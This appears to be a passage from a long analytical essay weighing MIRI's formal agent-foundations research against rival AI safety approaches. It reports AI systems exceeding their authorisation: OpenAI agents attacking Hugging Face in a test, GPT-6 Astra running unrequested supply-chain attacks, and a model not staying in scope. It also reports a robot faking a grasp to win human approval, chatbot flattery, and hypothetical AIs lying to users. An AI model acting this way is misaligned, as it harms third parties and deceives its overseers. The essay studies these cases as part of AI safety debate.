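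Whether to start now or wait depends partly on how long the theory would take. Suppose, as an invented example, that advanced AI is 25 years away and the theory will take either 8 or 20 years. A theory started now has a 10 per cent chance of fitting the AI. If researchers wait 15 years, they will know more and the chance rises to 80 per cent, but they will have only 10 years left. Starting now succeeds 10 per cent of the time, because there is time to finish either way. Waiting succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the theory takes 8 years and never if it takes 20, so waiting is better if the chance of the theory taking 8 years is above 12.5 per cent.

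Sinick therefore didn't need to be confident that the work would be quick. But the example understates the value of starting early, because people who start now can change direction as they learn more, and some of what they have already learned may still be useful. It also assumes that someone competent will be ready to begin after 15 years.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* claims that people can already make progress on research that will make later systems easier to align. It identifies reliable agent designs as the area with the most questions that people can work on now. This answers the objection that there is nothing to do yet, but it doesn't show that the results will apply to the AI that is eventually built.

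Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, had a simpler reason for doubt. He thought AI was probably centuries away. Sinick gave his opinion a fair amount of weight. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Muehlhauser reported asking Aaronson about his two published objections, that AI seemed further off than people worried about it tended to think and that nobody could know what to do about it. Aaronson said that the second followed from the first. Muehlhauser replied in the thread that he would mostly agree if he thought AI was several centuries away.

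Muehlhauser then asked what Aaronson would think if he accepted Muehlhauser's forecast that AI would arrive much sooner. Aaronson answered that if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within, say, a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different. Muehlhauser did not ask how they would differ, so Aaronson's answer did not endorse MIRI's mathematics. In 2022 Aaronson went to work on AI safety at OpenAI, where his best-known project was a hidden statistical watermark for text written by a language model.

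Sinick's doubts also depended partly on how far away AI was. He told Yudkowsky that if he learned that there had been much more progress towards general AI than he had thought, he would have to re-evaluate his position entirely. He could imagine then valuing MIRI's research very highly, or still rejecting it for new reasons. AI has progressed a great deal since then, so neither man's original reason for doubt still holds. But having less time also makes it less likely that anyone will finish a long theoretical programme.

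Wentworth did not think short timelines were a reason to stop theoretical work. In 2021 he gave his own theoretical plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median forecast put advanced AI only about 10 to 15 years away. He would not change his strategy much until about 18 to 24 months remained, because he expected partial progress on basic understanding to be worth far more than anything else he could do. His argument depends on a partial theory being useful, which many critics deny.

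In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Dewey gave another reason to think that some of the formal work could safely wait. He argued that if a lack of basic understanding exposes people to many unforeseen problems, some of those problems will probably appear in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers who care about safety could then notice that they needed the missing theory. He granted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, and that the early ones might be too rare, come too late or not point clearly to the formal work.

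Some failures have appeared early. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), public benchmarks already measure deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). But the corrections tried in that paper are new training methods and data, not a theory of agents. If these failures come from the kind of confusion MIRI worried about, people have not made the connection as readily as Dewey hoped.

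### When nobody else will do the work

Dewey thought that AI researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect the formal work than other safety research, so funding it would make a large difference if the work turned out to matter. It was also easy to fund, because MIRI could expand if it had more money, while other technical safety projects usually also took a lot of his staff's time.

To see how much neglect can matter, suppose every doubling of a field's size brings the same amount of progress. The value of one more researcher is then roughly proportional to the chance that the field helps, divided by the number of people already in it. If one field has a 10 per cent chance of helping and 10 researchers, and another has a 50 per cent chance and 1,000 researchers, adding one person to the smaller field is worth twenty times as much as adding one to the larger. This assumes that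 the two fields would be equally valuable if they helped. It also assumes that partial progress counts, but an eleventh researcher may add nothing if a theory is useless until it is complete.

Dewey favoured the formal work less strongly than this. He expected his grants to be valuable mostly because they would lead more people to understand both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. The formal work seemed much less useful for that, because it had so little support among AI researchers. He was therefore much keener to fund other safety work, although he still wanted some of the formal work to continue.

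Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is unimportant. In a 2013 discussion of how easy it was to make progress on neglected questions, Steinhardt said that other people had already explored almost every promising idea he'd had as a researcher. He guessed that people in machine learning use up most of the easy applications of a new tool within five years. In his view, MIRI could prove new results about programs that reason about each other's proofs because it had invented the subject and nobody else studied it. He compared this with his high school hobby of making up mathematical objects and working out their properties.

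Christiano agreed that this subject was a toy problem where one should expect fast progress. But he thought so many theoretical questions were plausibly important, and so few able people were working on them, that nobody should be surprised if MIRI made headway on some. Steinhardt's point is a good reason not to treat the number of new theorems as evidence of their value, but it doesn't show that the questions are unimportant.

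In 2013 Shulman wrote that people such as Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, already considered the risk from AI but thought it was too early to act. He expected more of the AI community to take up the problem as AI came visibly closer. Another participant replied that MIRI would still be valuable even if all it did was get such people started a couple of years earlier, especially if some of the steps had to happen in order.

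Far more people work on AI safety now than in 2013, as Shulman predicted, so the field as a whole is much less neglected. But few of them chose formal work on agents, which has lost the main institution that supported it. Dewey's argument for keeping a little of this formal work going is therefore stronger now, unless AI can do the work instead.

### Shulman's fast researchers

Shulman's argument that AI could solve the problem in less than a month assumed 100 to 500 AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast as people. A hundred such AIs would do 10,000 person-years of work in a month, compared with at most 2,500 for 50 people over 50 years. Their speed also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about serial work, which has to be done in order and so can't be sped up by adding researchers. The AIs would do 50 years of such thinking in about 15 days.

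Shulman did not think these AIs would have to be dangerous. People can stop one another from committing crimes, and an AI's designers can also change its desires, test copies of it and read its internal states. The AIs could meanwhile improve the controls on later, more capable AIs.

Wei Dai doubted that AIs of modest ability could do this work, because he thought most of the difficulty lay in philosophy. Shulman suggested that they would only need to predict what human philosophers would conclude. Dai answered that an AI that could do that through general intelligence would probably already be superhuman at many other things, and therefore highly dangerous. Shulman then proposed much smaller tasks, such as finding a computer-checkable proof of a lemma, or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. People could chain many such tasks together, have the AIs check each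 other, and inspect a random sample of the results.

Dai saw that this left much of the work to people. If humans have to do even 1 per cent of the 50-year chain themselves, their part takes six months, however fast the AIs are. Finishing everything within a month would require a human share below about 0.08 per cent. Dai thought it would be quite risky for people to supervise so little, particularly when experience with slower AIs might not have prepared them for it.

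He also expected such AIs to help more with making AI capable than with making it Friendly, since technical problems would suit them better. Unless everyone agreed to hold back or was forced to, someone would use them to build a dangerous successor first. Shulman accepted that this was the biggest challenge for his plan, but pointed out that the leader in a technological arms race has often been more than a month ahead. He also thought that AIs with mainly technical skills could still help by writing software to detect bad behaviour or by creating other AIs that were better at philosophy. Dai replied that the plan seemed to work only in a narrow range of conditions. Countries that cooperated well enough to make it safe could delay advanced AI instead and take as long as they needed.

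### AI doing research in 2026

The strongest evidence for Shulman's view concerns problems with a measurable answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, researchers in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods and data that would correct ten known failures in language models. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general ability. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, but their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the agents' results.

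The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The researchers had to produce their methods in a single attempt, and eight hours is very little time for research. More importantly, people had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it. Logical counterfactuals, the central unsolved problem in MIRI's decision theory, have no such benchmark, because the problem is to define a right answer.

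Duclaux and colleagues' study of programs that read each other's code is the closest example of AI helping with the foundations of agency. AI agents wrote most of the formal proofs, but the researchers did not rely on the agents to decide whether the theorems mattered for safety.

AI can already do some of the work that MIRI once needed mathematicians for, so a person who mainly proves lemmas is easier to replace than in 2013. It also makes someone who can find the right question more valuable, because AI can now help work out the consequences much faster. However, nobody has shown that AI can do all of the research in weeks.

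*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) develops a worry much like Dai's. It argues that automated alignment research could fail even if the AIs produce what looks like a solution and are not trying to sabotage the work. Some important tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise. AIs may therefore make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice, and people may become confident in an AI that is unsafe.

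This also limits how much the AIs can help by checking each other. If each of three reviewers independently has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a flawed argument, the chance that a majority accepts it is 2.8 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10 per cent. Computer-checked proofs avoid this problem for the steps of an argument, but not for the choice of what to prove.

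### Helping careless developers too

A theory that helps people build AI of any kind may help careless developers as much as careful ones. A participant in the 2013 discussion of the tiling paper raised this worry while trying to interpret Aaronson's doubts. Another participant thought Aaronson had meant something else, but the worry doesn't depend on what he meant.

The strength of the concern about speeding up AI depends on who needs the theory. When someone objected that people could build general AI without solving the Löb problem, a defender of the research agreed but said that a Friendly AI would need the solution. If only a Friendly AI needs it, a careless developer would gain little from it. Steinhardt, however, expected that the builders of any advanced AI would have to solve most of MIRI's problems and would do so as a side effect of other work.

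If Steinhardt was right, MIRI's results would be useful to careless developers but would not necessarily bring AI any closer. If advanced AI requires two advances, and separate teams will take 10 years to make one and 4 years to make the other, completing the second today still leaves AI 10 years away. A result speeds up AI only if people would have been held up without it, and Steinhardt thought other problems were holding them up.

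Dai was more worried. In a 2013 exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that people would have to get most of the way to building general AI before they could start on many of the problems specific to making it Friendly, and that those problems would then take a long time to solve. He thought MIRI was concentrating on topics that would bring advanced AI closer, such as decision theory and logical uncertainty. He preferred work on ethics and the nature of philosophy, which as far as he could tell would not speed up AI.

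Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that MIRI's work could do more harm than good on average. Dai replied that every researcher working on general AI says the same. Yudkowsky answered that good intentions rarely backfire completely, and that it had taken him years to accept that AI research could be an exception. Another participant thought it odd to compare someone working directly on making an AI benevolent with people who assume benevolence will come about without such work. That is a fair point about motives, but people with different motives can use the same theorems just as well.

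The value of research that speeds up both a theory of safe AI and dangerous AI depends on which it speeds up more. Suppose that the theory is 30 years away and dangerous AI is 25 years away. A result that brings the theory forward by two years and dangerous AI by six months narrows the gap from 5 years to 3.5. If it brings dangerous AI forward by three years instead, the gap grows to 6.

So far there is little sign that the theorems have sped up the development of dangerous AI, because companies built the leading systems without them. Their absence from these systems is also a reason to doubt their benefit. A future theory that designers could use would renew the concern about speeding up dangerous AI.

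### Keeping results secret

Yudkowsky responded to the danger by arguing that people should mostly not publish information that would bring advanced AI closer. MIRI later announced, in 2018, that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. The policy mainly affected the programme it had begun in 2017, and some of the mathematics still appeared in public.

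Dai argued in 2013 that secrecy would not be enough, because attackers have an advantage in information security and a group with valuable secrets has to spend much more than the people trying to steal them. When someone suggested the kind of security that had mostly worked for the Manhattan Project, he was not convinced that MIRI could afford it. He also thought that gathering 10 to 50 of the world's most talented people to work on Friendly AI would encourage competitors, even if none of the results leaked.

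A single wealthy donor could perhaps fund a secret team. Dai replied that it might struggle to attract talent and might have to be small, which would leave fewer people to notice a dangerous mistake.

Secrecy also weakens most of the reasons for funding the research. Outside reviewers cannot check unpublished proofs for gaps. Researchers elsewhere may unknowingly repeat the work, and they cannot use a private result to make their own systems safer. Donors have to rely on the judgement of the people asking for money. Outsiders still cannot tell whether MIRI's secrecy kept anything dangerous from careless developers.

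## What critics proposed instead

Even a donor who expects formal Friendly AI research to do some good should fund something else if the alternative would do more. Between 2012 and 2017, critics proposed AI that only gives advice, work on people and institutions, AI that learns from human judgement, and experiments on existing machine learning systems. People have since tried versions of all four.

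### AI that only gives advice

Karnofsky's model for a safer AI was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky pointed out that the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after a calculation. Both work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only reports it, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could nearly always include the calculation without the step that acts on it. For example, Watson answered questions on a television quiz, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers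 with a score beside each.

Karnofsky thought a tool in this sense would have no goals of its own, unlike what the institute called an oracle, an AI that has goals but that people confine to answering questions. He thought a tool would not need to act to gather data, because it could work from the data it had and explain what else people should collect. He also expected a very intelligent tool to help people work out how to make an agent safe, and to let them test a utility function before giving it to an agent. Theory about Friendliness developed before such a tool existed might then be unnecessary.

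Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), to which Muehlhauser and Shulman contributed. He said such a tool would have to understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan. Nobody had said how to do any of these things safely.

Explaining the plan is difficult. The full reason for one of Deep Blue's chess moves is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not check that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers might therefore reward the tool for giving users accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that he will certainly die of it soon. He despairs and kills himself,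 which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If designers rewarded good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, the tool might lie to users when lying led to better outcomes.

Yudkowsky argued that building an advice-only AI would take mostly the same skills as building a safe agent, not that it was a bad idea. But he conceded that an AI that never modified itself would avoid the problems of self-modification, and that his team would then put less emphasis on the mathematics of self-reference. That mathematics includes the tiling results, so the concession matters a good deal for the value of the formal research. A year later, in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he said the work would not be "a tiniest bit less relevant" to an AI that only made plans. That is hard to reconcile with the concession unless the planner also rewrites itself.

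The work on decision theory may be more useful for a tool. A participant in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, noticed an ambiguity in the step that predicts results. The program could predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if the program recommends it. Suppose a thousand investors consult copies of the same program. One investor buying a share barely changes its price, but if the program recommends buying, all thousand buy and the price jumps. To evaluate its advice, the program has to consider what follows from its own output, which is a form of the problem of logical counterfactuals.

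Karnofsky also thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking. Computers reassign memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that consults them because the rest runs out of sight. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion expected people to build agents anyway. Some thought a tool would be easy to turn into an agent, and one thought human curiosity made agents inevitable. Another wrote that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," pointing to agents' advantages in speed and capability.

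Those who expected tool AI to be turned into agents were right. OpenAI's ChatGPT was close to a tool when it appeared in 2022, since it wrote an answer and the user decided what to do with it. Within about three years, companies had connected similar models to web browsers and programming software so that the models could carry out tasks themselves. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate the calculation from the action, because the same model can advise or act depending on the software around it. But that separation also made it easy to turn an adviser into an agent.

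Chatbots have never fully met Karnofsky's definition of a tool. Programmers chose the factors that Google Maps uses and can inspect them, but nobody can directly read the factors behind a language model's answer. Chatbots also flatter their users, partly because people often give higher ratings to answers they agree with. Flattery is a mild example of a problem Yudkowsky had warned about, that a system that only displays text could still mislead people. His conclusion that preventing this required specialists in Friendly AI has less support, because researchers have reduced flattery by changing how they train models and measuring the result.

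### Changing people and institutions

In 2013, Sinick proposed alternatives such as teaching rationality and spreading concern for global welfare, which did not depend on any particular design of AI. He told Yudkowsky that the most effective step was probably to get good people into positions of future influence. He thought there was a fairly high chance that the world's elites would handle the creation of AI well, and that having good people in those positions would increase that chance.

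Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. His rule was to work directly on the hardest problem, but he made an exception for the Center for Applied Rationality, a new non-profit that taught reasoning skills in workshops. He thought its teaching brought more resources to Friendly AI and that it would later support itself. He also thought a community of rational altruists in 1996 would have saved him ten years. Sinick thought Yudkowsky's writing on rationality and his community building had probably done substantial good already, and the two disagreed mainly about what Yudkowsky should do next.

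The community they had in mind did produce researchers and money for AI safety. It is much harder to tell how much the training contributed, because people who sign up for reasoning workshops are often already interested in AI safety.

*Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* argues for widening moral concern even further, to more sentient beings, and for putting this ahead of work on aligning AI. One respondent agreed that designers who gave more weight to animals would build better AI, other things being equal, but found it implausible that people must first free themselves of moral error before they can build an AI that avoids serious moral errors. A more basic limit is that a designer with excellent values can't pass them on to an AI whose goals they can't control.

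The record of placing people in positions of influence is mixed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat. Amodei went from advising Open Philanthropy to running Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI. That is a success for Sinick's approach if Anthropic makes the whole industry more careful, but it could be harmful if Anthropic mostly adds a competitor to the race.

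Sinick also suggested that lobbying for government regulation of AI research might be promising. Another participant had extremely low confidence that it would reduce the risk rather than increase it. Sinick cited the Montreal Protocol, a very successful international treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a precedent. The other participant replied that experiments had already confirmed what was destroying the ozone. No experiment had shown how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, so governments would have to act on much weaker evidence.

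MIRI chose policy ten years later. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI aims for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments will not agree, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. MIRI had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. At a forum in the US Senate in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday caused by AI.

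MIRI was still more pessimistic than Sinick, who expected elites to cope fairly well. It thought its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. One of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should do technical work to support safety standards, partly by drawing on its experience with agent foundations. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation in the next one to three years.

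No government has agreed to the halt MIRI wants. Donor support has also been modest. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years with a goal of $6 million, and it reported $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Its governance team has been productive, though, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers from the team for a leading machine learning conference. Policy is therefore an active alternative, but its results so far give little reason to think it reduces the risk more than technical work does.

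### Learning from human judgement

Dewey estimated a 75 per cent chance that other research was more promising than the formal work, mainly because of an idea he took from Christiano. The idea was to train an AI directly to reason and decide in ways that match human examples or win human approval. Ordinary training rewards a network for its results, whatever way of deciding it develops to achieve them. Under Christiano's proposal, people would also judge the reasoning.

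Suppose an AI is planning how to cut a hospital's costs. People would rate both the finished plan and the steps towards it, such as which savings the AI considered and how it weighed the danger to patients. To reach a very harmful decision, the AI would have to take a series of steps that people endorse. It also wouldn't look for strange loopholes unless people approved of doing so.

MIRI feared that small mistakes in an advanced AI's design could be disastrous, but Christiano thought there was a lot of room for error. In his view, an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of it killing the user. He pictured the right behaviour as the centre of a "massive crater" of behaviour that is good enough. He thought an AI that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the answers will move it towards the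 centre.

This is compatible with the claim that human values are a tiny subset of all possible values, because an AI can know that it should ask before it knows all the answers. Success depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and errors are never corrected, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of going wrong within 100 steps. If each error instead has a 90 per cent chance of being corrected at the next step, the AI is off course only about 1.1 per cent of the time, however many steps it takes. The second figure is not reassuring if a single error can kill everyone or prevent people from making corrections.

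Dewey therefore also wanted AI to be conservative. A conservative system would notice when it was in an unfamiliar situation, when it was unsure that people would approve, or when an action could cause serious harm. It would then consult people more and take fewer risks.

He also preferred this approach because it suited the machine learning of the time and did not require researchers to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance. He would have been very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced AI. He still worried that learned rules might make it much harder to align an AI far more capable than a human, and that parts of the formal work might prove necessary. He also thought that his arguments were loose and that few people had tested the idea.

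Soares replied that finding a way to direct an AI's reasoning at the right problems would be particularly hard late in its development. Designers who understood only the experimental side of the subject would have to make many important decisions by guesswork and trial and error. MIRI thought other safety research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on the theory.

Companies chose Christiano's side of this argument, at least in their methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A program learned to score the clips in a way that predicted their answers, and the robot then practised getting high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without a written definition of one.

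In the same project, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The training rewarded whatever people approved of, and they approved of this by mistake.

OpenAI used this kind of training to turn language models into assistants. In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of the human ratings with ratings from a model that followed a short list of written principles. This costs less, but it passes on any mistakes the rating model makes. Companies also reward models for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a computer can check. This makes the models much more capable, but it is the kind of training Dewey wanted to avoid, because it rewards any reasoning that leads to the right answer. Developers have therefore tested human approval of a system's output much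 more than of its reasoning.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, rated the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the rating covers a system that people can still watch and switch off. But a model that advanced would probably have worried most participants in the 2013 debate, and it appears to behave acceptably without any formal theory of agency.

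OpenAI has had more trouble. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation during a test. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A conservative AI of the kind Dewey described would have stopped and asked. OpenAI found the problem before release, so in this case people could still correct it.

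Unlike the formal work so far, learning from human judgement has clearly proved applicable, since every leading company uses some form of it. Nobody knows whether it will be enough for AI that is much more capable than its supervisors.

### Experiments on existing systems

Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) made the best-known early case for experimental safety research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

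- It might knock over a vase because going straight through is faster.
- It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It has to learn what its owners want from only occasional feedback, for example that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.
- It should try new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

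Researchers could study all five problems in existing systems and find out fairly quickly whether a remedy worked. The formal work has no such feedback. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2012, saying that complex plans usually fail without feedback.

The four technical advisers who took part in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's papers that year were all among the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their low opinion of the formal work therefore came from people who had chosen a different approach. They may still be right, since they may have chosen their approach because they understood the weaknesses of MIRI's. But their research preferences and their reviews of MIRI are not separate pieces of evidence.

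A recent test concerns the robot's first problem, harm that a system does while pursuing its task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have been more willing to exceed its instructions, or it may simply have been better at finishing an attack once it had started.

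This is more specific than anything the formal theory can offer about a real system, and developers can repeat the test after they change the training. The test does not show why the model behaves this way. It also cannot rule out the failures that MIRI worried about most, which would appear only when an AI was capable enough to succeed.

### Funding approaches that are likely to fail

A field that puts all its money into the most promising approach may have nothing left if that approach fails. Steinhardt defended MIRI on these grounds in 2013, although he doubted its mathematics. He thought researchers with different intuitions should pursue their own programmes, so it was reasonable for MIRI to continue. He distinguished this from saying that MIRI's research was the most important work anyone could do.

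The value of a second approach depends on how often it works when the main one fails. To use invented numbers, the main approach might have a 60 per cent chance of making AI safe and the formal work a 10 per cent chance.

| When the formal work succeeds | Chance that at least one approach succeeds | Gain from the formal work |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the main approach also does | 60 per cent | None |
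| Independently of the main approach | 64 per cent | 4 points |
| Only when the main approach fails | 70 per cent | 10 points |

If the formal programme costs $50 million, it adds 0.8 points per $10 million in the independent case and 2 points in the most favourable case. If another $10 million for the main approach would add 1 point, the formal work is the better use of the money only if it tends to succeed where the main approach fails.

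There is some reason to think the formal work could help where learning from human judgement fails, because it does not assume that people can recognise good reasoning when they see it. Dewey said that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about the formal work, but also more pessimistic about technical safety research in general. The two approaches could easily fail together, since both need time and developers who will use them. If human approval fails to control a very capable neural network, a theory that does not describe neural networks may not help either.

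A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update made a more hopeful argument for variety. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress came suddenly once Einstein dropped that idea. The commenter wanted more of the field's resources to go to people developing their own approaches.

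The example shows that a shared mistake can keep a field stuck, but not how often an unusual approach is right, since people remember Einstein and forget those whose unusual approaches failed. It is also a poor argument for giving more money to one group of like-minded mathematicians. The commenter worried that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts. Four small teams with different starting points would provide more variety than one team four times as large.

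One participant in the 2013 debate defended spending "several careers and a few million dollars" on the tiling research, and said the case for it would be weaker if Yudkowsky were the ten-thousandth clever person working on string theory. Another participant, almost certainly Sinick, replied that he was not arguing against funding the research, but that Yudkowsky's own time was worth more than the money.

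Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size in 2017 because he wanted enough formal work for people to be reasonably likely to find out if it was more important than it looked. That much work would keep producing evidence about whether it applies to advanced AI, and would give other researchers a chance to encounter it and become advocates.
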